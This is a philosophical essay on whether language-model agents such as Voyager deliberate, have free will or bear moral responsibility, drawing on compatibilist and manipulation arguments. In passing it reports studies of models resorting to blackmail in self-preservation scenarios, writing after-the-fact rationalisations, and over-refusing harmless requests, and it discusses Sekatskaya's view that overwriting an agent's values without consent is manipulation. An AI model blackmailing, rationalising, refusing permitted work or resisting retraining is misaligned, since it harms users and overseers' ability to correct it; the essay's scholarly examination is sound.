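In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar objects that a score of 60% or 70% can't be interpreted without a human baseline. The experts had written criteria rather than analyses like the models'. When he and a colleague asked models to write criteria instead, the models scored as high as 89% against the experts' criteria. He concludes that models can already reason well about single cases described in text, or soon will. This is a fair correction, though writing criteria for good reasoning is a different task from reasoning well.

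### Understanding reasons and acting on them

Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, which is recognising and understanding reasons, from practical competence, which is being disposed to act on them. Someone can know what she ought to do and still not do it. *MoReBench* tests analytical competence, and Lazar acknowledges that most of his own work does too.

One of Lazar's studies suggests how a model might recognize a reason without acting on it. He and his colleagues asked models for help in getting around rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, when helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused about as often as they did when refusal was clearly right. Lazar thinks that this comes from how OpenAI trained them and that they can tell the cases apart. If so, they resemble the agoraphobic man, who may understand why he should leave the house.

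Another of his studies comes close to testing whether a model recognises reasons in an intelligible pattern, as Fischer and Ravizza require. The researchers wrote seven versions of a statement, each clearly better than the last, and had models choose between each version and a fixed alternative. A coherent model should choose the statement more often as it improves. A model that prefers saving 20 people to some alternative, but not saving 40, has the same problem as Eric. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, and a model without the later stages of training scored 10%.

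It is also hard to tell from a model's text which reasons it acted on. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 trolley problems. The models appealed more to duties and fairness when they reasoned before choosing, and more to consequences, such as the number of lives saved, when they chose first and explained afterwards. So the explanation a model gives after deciding may be a poor guide to how it would have reasoned beforehand.

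Even reasons that appear before the decision may not have produced it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model's decision depended on a given sentence by having the model rewrite everything after it many times. In scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail, sentences about self-preservation had only a small effect on whether it did, so self-preservation was probably not the motive, though a reader of the transcript would naturally think it was.

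### Is sampling a kind of choice?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no amount of such reasoning makes a language model responsible for what it writes:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can make commitments.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
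4. Language models have no such thoughts and can't take their actions as their own.
5. So language models are not fitting targets of praise or blame.

He explains the second step with a thermometer that reads 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If it is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. A person who thinks there is a dog in the yard can be mistaken, because the thought means something to her. Similarly, someone who makes a promise understands that she is bound to keep it and can later admit that she failed.

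A model picks tokens at random, so it may give different answers to the same question. Keshet is surely right that this randomness makes an output unpredictable but doesn't make it the model's own, though it can look like choosing among alternatives. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and "no" a probability of 10%, it will answer "no" about one time in ten, and nothing in its reasoning will explain why. Sanchis's random switch had the same problem.

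But this doesn't show that the model makes no choices. Users can often turn the randomness off, so that the model always takes the most probable token, without removing whatever choosing it did before. Random picks early in a chain of thought could play the role of chance in Dennett's two-stage model, by bringing up one consideration rather than another for the model to weigh later. Past the commitment boundary, the final answer usually has most of the probability, so random picks will seldom change it.

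Keshet would deny that any weighing happens in the later text. He thinks a reasoning model only continues statistical patterns, and that when it selects among candidate answers, it uses likelihood, consistency or someone else's scoring rule. As part of his case, he writes that models learn to predict human text and that sampling begins only after training. That describes the first stage of training well, but developers of reasoning models usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model's reasoning is then no longer just an imitation of how people write, though this training doesn't give it commitments.

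Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, have a more general objection. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. They can distinguish the noughts-and-crosses program that searches from the one that uses a table, even though both make identical moves. Experiments that edit a chain of thought are therefore relevant evidence for them, and that evidence varies by case. The intermediate results on a hard mathematics problem help to produce the conclusion, as reasons should, while the text in the "Baby Shark" case supplied an excuse.

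Keshet could reply that even the right internal organisation would leave out what the states mean to the system. But that reply would apply to any program, so the details of sampling and training would no longer matter to his argument. He would also need to explain what gives the states of a human brain their meaning, and he says only that such meaning may have a physical basis.

His point about commitment is harder to answer. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking one in another, without ever reconciling the two. A functionalist can agree that this is a serious defect, but she thinks being committed to a claim means sticking to it, noticing conflicts with it, and either acting on it or openly giving it up. Judging by Lazar's coherence scores, existing models do this imperfectly, and better ones might do it well. The fourth step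 of Keshet's argument would then apply to today's models but not necessarily to later ones.

### Giving reasons without being answerable

A forum post titled *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* raises a similar worry without relying on a theory of meaning. It argues that until recently, anything that could speak and reason could also be held to account, so nobody had to ask whether a thing could do the first without the second. We test whether people are responsible partly by asking for their reasons, and language models reproduce this practice of giving reasons. When researchers say that a model "wants" to avoid a filter, the word may help predict the model's behaviour and still suggest, without evidence, that there is somebody to hold responsible.

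The historical claim is too strong. Children can often give reasons for what they did, yet we hold them less responsible than adults. Alexandra could probably have explained why she robbed the store. But the post is right that fluent reasons are weaker evidence of responsibility in a model than in a person, and the experiments on rationalisation weaken that evidence further. To be answerable, an agent has to be able to give the reasons it acted on, not just a justification, and to act differently if those reasons turn out to be bad.

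According to one reply to the post, language models can't be responsible because they can't make amends, suffer penalties or exist continuously as one thing. All three matter a lot if the purpose of blame is to repair relationships or change behaviour. The first two matter less to whether someone deserves blame, since a poisoner who dies an hour after his victim can't make amends or be punished but may still deserve it. Without continuous existence, though, we may not be able to say what deserves the blame.

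### Which kind of depth does longer reasoning add?

Longer reasoning always means more computation, because the network runs again for every token. Some evidence suggests that it can also mean comparing more options. In Scalena and colleagues' mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b often became fairly confident of one or more other answers before reaching its final one, and the chains of reasoning where this happened were more than twice as long as the rest (688 tokens against 306). Separate attempts at the same problem tended to go through the same wrong answers, so these were probably not just noise. On easy recall questions, however, most of the extra text seems to add only computation.

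The experiments provide little evidence that models look further ahead when they reason for longer. Looking ahead means working out what would follow from an action, and a chain of thought can carry out many steps of inference without doing this, as in a proof. Most of the questions in these experiments had a correct answer, and giving it had no consequences.

The evidence that models examine their own reasoning is mixed. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's reading also shifted a lot, so these passages are more than a style of writing. But they could not establish that the shifts happened at the same moments as the passages. None of the experiments tested whether a model that reasons for longer also questions its goals. No setting for reasoning effort has been shown to make a model check whether it is minimising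 the right thing, as the dispatcher does.

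## What does richer planning add to longer deliberation?

The two-step dispatcher can only choose between ambulance A, with a total wait of 25 minutes, and ambulance B, with a total of 14, however long it spends adding up waiting times. Suppose it could instead send A to the first caller and immediately move B towards the predicted location of the second call. The first caller would wait 5 minutes and the second 7, a total of 12. Comparing A and B more carefully would never produce this plan, because it isn't one of the options the program compares.

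An agent's ability to construct new options, hold a plan over time or evaluate its own goals doesn't depend on how long it deliberates over the options it already has. Philosophers have tied all three abilities to free will or to agency more generally, and some agents built around language models now seem to have at least the beginnings of them.

### Constructing options

Theories of choice usually start from a well-defined set of options, and *Options as mentalia*, a 2026 conference abstract, notes that philosophers have written little about where that set comes from. One exception is the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who argued in 2016 that constructing options is what distinguishes free agents from simple animals. He takes it for granted that people have free will, and reasons roughly as follows:

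1. On many compatibilist accounts, an agent is free if its actions depend in the right way on how it evaluates its options.
2. Honeybees and rabbits meet this condition. A bee that weighs staying in one patch of flowers against moving on would move on if the patch were poorer.
3. So the condition can't explain why people are free and bees are not.
4. People can construct far more options, and more varied ones, than any bee, and this does explain it.

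In this way, people gain what Sripada calls *latitude*. While a rat at a fork in a maze considers going left or right, a student planning her spring break considers parties, a visit home, biochemistry, extra shifts in the cafeteria and a week of painting, and begins to wonder whether she wants to be a doctor at all.

The second step of Sripada's argument is too quick. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to understand reasons, including moral ones, and a bee doesn't, so at least one compatibilist account separates people from bees without counting options. But Sripada has still found something their account leaves out, since someone could respond perfectly to every reason for and against two options without ever thinking of a third.

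An agent's options multiply quickly when it can treat a combination of steps as a single step. With four basic actions, there are 4 × 4 = 16 sequences of two. If the agent stores all 16 as ready-made steps, it has 20 steps to choose from, and by choosing two it can produce any sequence of two, three or four basic actions. That makes 16 + 64 + 256 = 336 sequences, compared with 16 when it chooses two steps from the basic actions alone.

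Sripada measures latitude by how many different ways an agent has of expressing its values and cares, and by how much those ways differ. He doesn't think more options always mean more freedom, because people could then make themselves freer by considering whether to wiggle a little finger once, twice or three times. By his measure, a chess program that examines billions of sequences has almost no latitude, because every sequence serves the same goal of winning.

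Latitude also depends on what the agent can imagine, while McCarthy's measure of freedom depends on what the agent can bring about. Neither ability seems to be enough for freedom on its own. A prisoner may think of many ways to escape and be unable to carry out any of them, and a man in an unlocked room may never think of trying the door. Incompatibilists will add that even if an agent imagines many futures, only one may be possible.

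### Holding a plan

Plans reduce the number of options an agent has to compare. The philosopher Michael Bratman developed a theory of intention around this fact in the 1980s. Suppose Jones has settled on the job at Swarthmore. Her intention is more than her strongest desire at the moment, because she doesn't reopen the question every morning. It also raises new questions, such as where to live, and rules out options that don't fit, such as signing a lease in Chicago. Her plan is partial, and she fills in the details as she goes. Bratman thought people need plans like this because they can't work everything out at the moment of action and have to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves.

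In 1988, Bratman and the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for a program with limited time to think. It works roughly like this:

1. The program proposes options. Some are ways of filling in its existing plans, and others are opportunities that arise because its surroundings have changed.
2. A filter checks each option against those plans and removes the ones that conflict with them.
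3. An override lets a conflicting option through if it has some feature that might justify changing the plan.
4. The program deliberates about whatever is left and adds its choice to its plans.

Suppose a dispatching program has reserved most of its ambulances for a football match. A call comes in that it could assign in 12 ways, but only 3 leave the match covered. If it looks three decisions ahead and each decision has the same number of options, it has 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 sequences to examine instead of 12<sup>3</sup> = 1,728. If someone's heart stops away from the stadium, the override lets the program consider the reserved ambulances again. The override has to be a quick check, because a program that deliberated over each conflict before deciding whether to override would save no time.

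This program deliberates less at each step than one without plans, but it is a richer agent in another respect, because what it does at four o'clock can depend on reasons it weighed that morning, and it can take on projects whose steps are worthwhile only together. This also partly answers McCarthy's question of when it makes sense for agents to limit their own options. Ruling out an option saves deliberation and lets the agent and others base further plans on the options that remain.

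Plans can also reduce control. If the dispatcher could not override its plan, it would leave the patient outside the stadium to die. On a reasons-responsive account, plans therefore make an agent freer only if it can abandon them when it has good reason to. Plans do not satisfy an incompatibilist, who sees this morning's plan as just another earlier cause.

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe agents with looser plans. A *language agent* is a language model inside a larger program that keeps written records of the agent's observations, goals and plans. The main examples live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent observes what happens around it, uses the model to draw general conclusions about its values and relationships, and writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as events unfold. One agent started with the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day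 party. It invited everyone in town, asked what they would like to do, and worked their answers into the plan.

In Smallville, the agent stores its plan in memory along with its observations. The plan affects behaviour because the model takes it into account, but nothing guarantees that the model will reject an option that conflicts with it. A written plan gives the agent some of the constancy that a bare language model lacks, but it doesn't meet Keshet's demand for commitments that the agent owns, because a plan can guide an agent that doesn't understand itself as bound by it.

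### Evaluating one's own goals

Sripada believes that people have latitude partly because they can think about their own desires. A smoker with a craving can smoke or not smoke. If he can also think about the craving, he has further options, such as weakening it or avoiding whatever sets it off.

Frankfurt's higher-order desires depend on this ability. He gave most weight to *second-order volitions*, which are desires about whether a particular first-order desire, such as a craving, should move you to act. Someone can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. In Frankfurt's example, a doctor wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want to take the drug.

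An addict who wants not to act on his craving is not free when he acts on it. Another addict may take the same drug for the same first-order reasons but not care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called this second kind of agent a *wanton*, and thought that animals and very young children are wantons too, however well some of them reason about how to get what they want.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent desires something when its memory contains a sentence saying that it does, provided the surrounding program gives that sentence the right role in producing behaviour. On the same approach, a dispatcher with the goal of keeping total waiting time low could have a second-order volition if it also stored a sentence saying that it wants this goal not to decide cases where a life is at risk. The sentence would have to change which goal controls the dispatcher's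 choices, which an experimenter could check by deleting it. A stricter test would require the dispatcher to write such sentences itself when it noticed a conflict.

The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it's unclear why it should represent the agent any more than a first-order one. Similarly, in a program, an instruction for the dispatcher to disregard another line of text has no special authority of its own, only the influence that the surrounding code and the model give it.

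The Smallville agents can reflect on their desires to some extent. One of them may conclude that it cares about its friends, but it is then only describing a first-order desire, not endorsing or rejecting it.

Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, makes the bolder claim that language models without any such surrounding program show features of compatibilist free will. She gave them moral dilemmas, added complications such as personal relationships and social pressure, and asked them to reconsider. Her claim rests on the models' ability to evaluate and revise their decisions. But a model may revise an answer because a request to reconsider suggests that the answer was wrong. A useful control would be to make the same request after both good and bad answers. If the model changed both equally often, it would be responding to the request and not to the reasons. Revising a judgement about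 a dilemma is also different from evaluating the goal behind it.

### How Voyager works

The boldest claim about free will in an artificial agent concerns Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft. Players explore, gather materials and make tools, with no set goal. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built Voyager around GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, without retraining it.

| Component | What it does | What happened when the researchers changed it |
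|---|---|---|
| Automatic curriculum | GPT-4 proposes the next task, given the agent's situation and its record of successes and failures | With random tasks, the agent found 93% fewer items |
| Skill library | Stores programs that worked and retrieves the five most relevant to a new task | Without it, progress levelled off in the later stages |
| Iterative prompting | GPT-4 writes a program, the game runs it, and GPT-4 revises it in light of errors and a second copy's verdict on whether the task is done | Without that verdict, the agent found 73% fewer items |

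Voyager's skill library constructs options in much the same way as the 336 sequences above. Once Voyager has a working program for making a stone shovel, it can use that program as a single step in a longer one. In a new world with four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass, it succeeded in every run and needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average, compared with 26 to 36 without the library. AutoGPT, another agent, had failed all four tasks, but it completed three of them at least once when the researchers gave it Voyager's library.

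ReAct, another rival, writes out its reasoning before it acts, but it achieved much less in these experiments. In three runs of up to 160 rounds, it never made even a wooden tool, while Voyager needed about six rounds to make one. Wang and colleagues adapted the rival systems to Minecraft themselves and ran each only three times, so the exact gap is uncertain. But it's hard to attribute such a large gap to ReAct not reasoning for long enough.

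Voyager holds plans only in a limited way. It is instructed to propose only the next immediate task, so, unlike the agents in Smallville, it has no written plan for the day. It sticks with a task for up to four rounds and then moves on.

Wang and colleagues wrote Voyager's ultimate goal, to make as many diverse discoveries as possible, into its instructions. GPT-4 decides whether iron or cactus should come next, and a second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the agent has succeeded, but neither evaluates whether variety is worth pursuing. The instructions also rule out building, planting and trading, because this version of GPT-4 couldn't see the screen to check the results. Many human players express themselves in Minecraft mainly by building. So although Voyager can write an enormous number of programs, its latitude is small on Sripada's measure.

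### Does Voyager have free will?

Frank Martela, a philosopher at Aalto University in Finland, says in an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* that something has *functional free will* if we can understand its behaviour only by assuming that it makes free choices. His abstract, reprinted in Ethical Psychology's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), applies List's three conditions to Voyager and to Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone. Martela concludes that the only viable explanation of either one includes goals, alternatives and intentions that guide its behaviour.

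Spitenik can show what the definition implies, but it isn't evidence about real machines, because its inventor decides how it behaves. Voyager is a better test, since Wang and colleagues published its algorithm, its instructions and its failures. *Interrogating artificial agency* holds that judging whether a system is an agent requires evidence of both its architecture and its behaviour, and we have both for Voyager.

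The case for intentional agency is good but incomplete. If Voyager is in a desert, its goal and what it has recorded about its surroundings explain why it would collect sand and cactus before looking for iron. Nobody could work out that order from the outer program alone. But when Voyager abandons a task, it does so because the outer program allows only four rounds, though an observer might think it had judged the task not worth the effort. So the intentional explanation is not the only viable one for everything Voyager does, and the mechanical explanation is better for when it gives up.

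The evidence for alternative possibilities is weaker. ScienceBlog's *AI Has Crossed a Philosophical Threshold* reports, as one of Martela's findings, that these agents make different choices in similar situations. But Voyager's researchers added a little randomness to the curriculum to make its tasks more diverse, and random variation isn't choice. List would look instead for several options at the level of the agent. The best explanation of Voyager's behavior seems to include these, since Voyager could attempt many tasks in any given situation. McCarthy would want to know whether Voyager compares those options. The instructions require GPT-4 to reason and then propose exactly one task, but they don't require it to work out what would follow from any other.

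Causal control is the condition Voyager meets most clearly. It made a golden sword when given that task, and a compass when given that one. Its behaviour varied with its current goal, as List's two counterfactuals require. The control is imperfect, because Voyager sometimes tries to make things that don't exist in the game, such as a copper sword, but people also sometimes attempt the impossible.

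By List's standard, then, Voyager has a fairly good claim to a narrow kind of free will. List calls Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but he doesn't claim, as Martela does, that current systems already have free will. He also rejects Martela's contrast between functional free will and "physical" free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes. List thinks free will is only a matter of how agents choose, so the contrast wrongly makes the functional kind sound second-rate.

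Voyager would fare less well under a stricter idea of agency. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier describes an agent as something that things can be "up to". It's plausibly up to Voyager whether to look for iron next, but not whether to build a house or stop exploring.

Martela draws only limited conclusions about blame. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he calls free will necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility, although the article also suggests that responsibility may move from developers to the AI. He told ZME Science that a drone's developer would still be mainly responsible, as a dog's owner is when the dog attacks a child. We scold the dog to change its behaviour, but few people think it deserves to suffer for what it did. The comparison therefore supports correcting an AI system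 but not blaming it in the strong sense.

### Sixteen hours of whose time?

Voyager dates from 2023 and does small tasks like making a shovel. Newer agents take on much longer work. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time at tasks that take skilled people that long. METR also warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

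Those 16 hours are the time that *people* need. An agent that spends six hours comparing designs for a piece of software gets the same time horizon as one that recognises the problem and finishes in ten minutes, if both succeed at the same tasks. An agent may even deliberate longest on the tasks it fails. Task length isn't a good guide to deliberation in people either, since copying out a long book takes weeks but involves hardly any decisions, while a surgeon may make a hard decision in seconds.

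A long time horizon is better evidence that an agent can hold a plan. An agent that kept losing track of what it had done and what remained would rarely finish two working days' worth of work. An experimenter could test whether the agent relies on its notes to keep the plan by deleting them halfway through and seeing whether it carried on. But the person who sets a task also sets its goal, so completing even a long task doesn't show that the agent can evaluate that goal.

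### Can an agent that waits for prompts be free?

Many AI systems do nothing until somebody gives them an instruction, and stop when they have carried it out. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that we shouldn't regard such systems as acting on their own. He sees them as collaborating with people, who initiate, supervise and manage what the machines do.

List replies that a system can have free will while it is making choices, even if it is on standby the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. He adds that some tasks would keep a system choosing for a long time, such as a military drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats nobody had described to it in advance. For List, taking the initiative is a matter of degree and depends on how complex, flexible and long-term a system's objectives are.

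Voyager shows that "prompted" can mean two things. Once someone starts it, Voyager runs in an endless loop, setting itself one task after another without human help. But inside the loop, GPT-4 acts only when the outer program sends it a prompt. If GPT-4 were the agent, the agent would be almost entirely passive. List holds that free will belongs to the whole system, not the device that runs it, just as it belongs to a person, not her brain. By the same reasoning, the agent here is Voyager, and the prompts inside the loop are part of how it thinks.

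A chatbot waiting for a prompt is more like an ambulance crew on call than the hibernating animal, because the animal's own body wakes it, whereas somebody else decides when a chatbot starts. The crew sets out only when the dispatcher calls, but we don't usually think this makes its decisions at the scene unfree. So List seems right that waiting for a prompt doesn't rule out free will.

Nyholm's point about supervision is harder to dismiss. If a person had to approve every step Voyager took, that person's judgement would control the result at least as much as Voyager's. Voyager also can't decline the work or choose whether to run, though it can choose what to do next while it is running. The crew, by contrast, can refuse a dangerous call or resign.

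## Can an agent be free if others set its goals?

Even if Voyager could decline to play Minecraft, its reasons would come from its instructions or from GPT-4's training, and people chose both. This is the strongest objection to the idea that deeper deliberation makes a machine free. However long a program deliberates, its makers set its goals and limits, so deliberating more may only make it better at carrying out their wishes.

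For example, suppose the ambulance operator sells subscriptions and programs the two-step dispatcher to count each minute that a subscriber waits as five. The first caller subscribes and the second does not. Sending A gives a weighted wait of 5 × 5 + 20 = 45 minutes, and sending B gives 5 × 8 + 6 = 46, so the program sends A, although B would cut the actual total wait from 25 minutes to 14. A program that looked ten steps ahead would still use the same weighting, and would probably favour subscribers more effectively by holding ambulances back for those likely to call next.

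A program that examined its own goals might notice the problem. But it would need a standard for judging them, which would also have come from somewhere. The philosopher Galen Strawson thinks people are in the same position. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall report in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?* that, in his view, a responsible person must have consciously chosen to be the way she is in certain mental respects. To make that choice, she would have needed principles to choose by, and she would have had to choose those too. An agent that reflects on its goals at ten levels still relies on an unexamined standard at the tenth.

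### Professor Plum and the dispatcher

In each case of Pereboom's four-case argument, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for his own advantage. Scientists control him in the first case, and in the last he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. According to a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), his decision always meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed. For instance, he acts on desires he endorses and would respond to some reasons not to kill. The table pairs each case with an invented dispatcher that favours subscribers. The comparison works only if this dispatcher is far more capable than the one that adds waiting times and understands moral reasons as well as Plum does.

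| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | Why the dispatcher favours subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button that alters his brain as he starts to reason | The operator alters its internal state as it starts to reason |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | A programmer gave it this priority before its first call |
| 3 | His community trained him strictly as a child | Trainers rewarded it for decisions that favoured subscribers |
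| 4 | He had an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world | It learned from old records that nobody had selected for this purpose |

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Plum is not responsible in Case 1, because the neuroscientists' intervention led him to kill.
2. Case 2 differs mainly in when they intervened, which seems irrelevant, so he is not responsible there either.
3. Training by a community can shape someone as thoroughly as programming, so he is not responsible in Case 3.
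4. In Case 4, no other agent set out to shape him, but causes beyond his control still determined his decision.
5. The best explanation of the first three verdicts is that such causes determined what he did, so he is not responsible in Case 4.

If the argument succeeds, determinism rules out the kind of responsibility that makes blame deserved. Deliberating longer wouldn't change this for Plum, since Pereboom could let him think for a month in each case. Researchers have already done something like Case 1 to a language model. In the "Baby Shark" experiment, they pushed Qwen3-4B towards a decision, and it wrote out reasons for that decision.

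### Ernie and his designer

In the philosopher Alfred Mele's zygote argument, nobody interferes with the agent during his life. Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, so she can work out which atoms to combine into a fertilised egg. The egg grows into Ernie, an exceptionally self-controlled man. Thirty years later he deliberates rationally, judges that a certain act is best and performs it, which brings about the event Diana wanted.

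Mele's argument has two premises:

1. Because of how Diana made him, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for what he does.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no important difference between how Ernie came to exist and how anyone else comes to exist in a deterministic universe.

If both are true, nobody in a deterministic universe is free. Mele does not endorse this conclusion, but the argument keeps him from endorsing compatibilism.

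Ernie is much like a designed agent. Diana chose his starting state for a purpose, and afterwards he reasoned for himself. Real developers are much less powerful than Diana, though. They can't predict what a model will do in a particular conversation years later, and they didn't intend much of what it does. This brings them closer to the community in Case 3. But if the second premise is true, a designer's ignorance doesn't make her creation any freer, because the causes beyond its control exist whether or not anyone foresaw their effects.

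### Did anyone choose their own starting point?

One reply is that people don't choose their genes, native language or parents either, and we don't normally conclude that nobody is responsible. A compatibilist can therefore go through Pereboom's cases backwards. If Plum may be responsible in Case 4, where he is an ordinary person, and no case differs in a relevant way from the next, he may also be responsible in Case 1.

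Philosophers call this a hard-line reply because it accepts that even a thoroughly manipulated person can be free. In *Resisting the manipulation argument*, McKenna (2014) defends it against Pereboom but admits that the opposite judgement is attractive. I don't think arguing in either direction settles the matter, since Pereboom starts from the case where responsibility seems least likely and the compatibilist starts from the case where it seems most likely. But both positions treat designed and undesigned agents alike. If Pereboom is right, neither kind is responsible in a deterministic world, and if McKenna is right, having a designer is no obstacle to responsibility.

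Design becomes a special problem only on a soft-line reply, which says that manipulated agents differ from agents who merely live in a deterministic world. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) defends such a reply to Case 1, arguing that Plum isn't even acting intentionally there. Pereboom had tried to avoid this problem by making the intervention slight. People can become more selfish after stubbing a toe or hearing that their team lost, and nobody thinks they stop being agents. But making the intervention slighter also makes it less obvious that Plum isn't responsible. Pereboom could also drop Case 1 and begin with Case 2, where nobody interferes with Plum's reasoning as he decides.

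*Manipulation and the Zygote Argument* rejects Mele's second premise, so it too finds an important difference between Ernie and the rest of us. One possible difference is that Diana intended Ernie's act. John Martin Fischer disputes the importance of this in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, where he imagines an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie intending him to perform the act thirty years later. Fischer finds their intention completely irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible. A critic can answer that Diana's intention guided her choice of atoms, whereas John and Mary could only hope. But this difference in power needn't make any difference to Ernie, who could have the same body, life and thoughts in both stories.

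If a designer's intention removed freedom, the results would be odd for trained models. Suppose a model refuses to help build a bomb, as its developers intended, but also gives some users bad medical advice, which they did not intend. The model would have a better claim to freedom when it gave the bad advice than when it refused to help build the bomb.

### When does an agent's history matter?

A more plausible soft-line reply is that an agent's history matters when it bypasses her own capacities. Mele imagines Ann, a philosopher who works twelve hours a day because she came to value her work that much. Her colleague Beth has other priorities until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values. The two women now think alike, but Mele counts only Ann as autonomous, because the brainwashers prevented Beth from using her capacity to assess the new values and perhaps reject them.

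In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's account to argue that even an ideal robot would not be responsible for its actions. Critics often name a capacity that robots lack, and roboticists reply that they will build it into the next generation. So Hakli and Mäkelä grant the robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values and adopt those that reasons best support. They still think it would lack autonomy, because engineers gave it these capacities.

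Beth's case supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because the brainwashers overrode values and capacities she already had, and a new robot has none to override. Hakli and Mäkelä also describe a mercenary who took his values from a tyrannical father, later questioned them and became a peace activist. They doubt that we can imagine a robot doing the same. But they have already granted that the robot in their argument can reflect critically on its values. They could reply that engineers built that ability, but the mercenary didn't build his own either.

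In *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* (2025), Mele considers agents with no past and asks whether responsible agents must have the right kind of history or need only lack the wrong kind. If an agent must have formed its values through earlier actions, a robot isn't responsible on its first day but might become so. If it only has to avoid a history like Beth's, a robot with all the right capacities could be responsible from the start, unless being engineered is itself the wrong kind of history. That claim would need a separate argument, which would also apply to Ernie.

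On this view, more deliberation can matter if it lets the agent assess the values it started with. The dispatcher that calculates ten steps ahead with a weight of five uses none of those steps to assess its values.

### Holding a machine responsible

Delarivière, in *Artificial Free Will*, thinks that where an agent's programming came from doesn't matter. He starts from the purpose of holding someone responsible. A community can try to stop an agent doing harm by destroying, isolating, punishing or rewarding it. With some agents, it can also use what he calls the responsibility strategy, holding them responsible and explaining why. This works when an agent can respond to blame and praise or understand the point of an obligation, and it usually does less harm than the other methods. On his account, an agent has free will if its ability to respond to reasons allows this strategy to work on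 it.

The strategy requires more than a change in behaviour. Updating an android's software could stop it from murdering people, but that wouldn't be holding the android responsible. For that, the android would have to grasp the reason against murder, apply it to its own plans and revise them. Delarivière therefore requires a system that can evaluate its own predictions and ways of choosing. This depth is measured in levels of reflection, not time. He accepts that a snap judgement can be an agent's own if the agent's earlier self-evaluation shaped it.

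Following Dennett, he uses Deep Blue's victory over world chess champion Garry Kasparov to reply to the objection about makers. The engineers deserve praise for building the program, much as Kasparov's parents and teachers deserve some credit for him. But Deep Blue was the source of the victory because it found the winning moves, even though it lacked the wider abilities that moral responsibility requires.

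Delarivière holds that manipulation excuses an agent only if its ability to respond to reasons was missing, impaired or too undeveloped to make the act its own. Plum could therefore be responsible in Case 2. If someone has put a removable device in Plum's brain that stops him from responding to reasons, we should treat the device as separate from him and deal with it first.

This account explains how we could hold a designed agent responsible, but it doesn't answer Pereboom's objection to deserved blame. Like other sceptics, Pereboom accepts that calling wrongdoers to account can do good. He denies that they deserve to suffer for what they did, and blame's good effects don't show that they deserve it.

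Delarivière's test is also harder for a language model to pass than it looks. A user may persuade a chatbot that its answer was unfair, and the chatbot may correct itself for the rest of the conversation. But if it keeps no record and gives the next user the same unfair answer, the user's explanation hasn't had the lasting effect we expect of blame. Retraining might fix that, but it is closer to the android's software update.

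### Changes that an agent makes to itself

We can judge an agent's freedom by how its values change as well as by where they started. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) lists five features of a full digital agent: it preserves itself, starts actions on its own, keeps its beliefs and intentions over time, responds to reasons at least weakly, and has a stable "personality frame". The frame consists of its basic reasoning abilities, lasting preferences and higher-order goals. A change the agent makes to itself is free if it fits the agent's values and doesn't violate this frame. If developers overwrite the agent's values without its consent, that counts as manipulation, as hypnosis would for a person.

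Suppose the dispatcher's deepest aim is to save lives. It notices that equal weights sometimes leave a cardiac patient waiting, and raises the weight for such patients to five. On Sekatskaya's account, this change would be free if the dispatcher had the other features of an agent. If the operator replaced the aim of saving lives overnight with pleasing subscribers, that would be manipulation.

The account is less helpful about where the first frame came from. Suppose that on the dispatcher's first day, the operator gave it the aim of pleasing subscribers. If it later rewrote its own rules to serve them better, the change would fit its values perfectly and seem to count as free. Ernie would also seem to count as free if he spent thirty years developing in line with the character Diana gave him. Sekatskaya can take the hard line and accept both results, but that doesn't address the objection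 that the first frame was the problem.

It also needs a way to distinguish manipulation from education. Parents change a small child's values without asking, and most of us don't think this prevents the child from growing up free. One natural distinction is that a small child doesn't yet have a stable frame to violate. The same would be true of a model early in its training, so the objection to overwriting would apply only once the model had developed such a frame.

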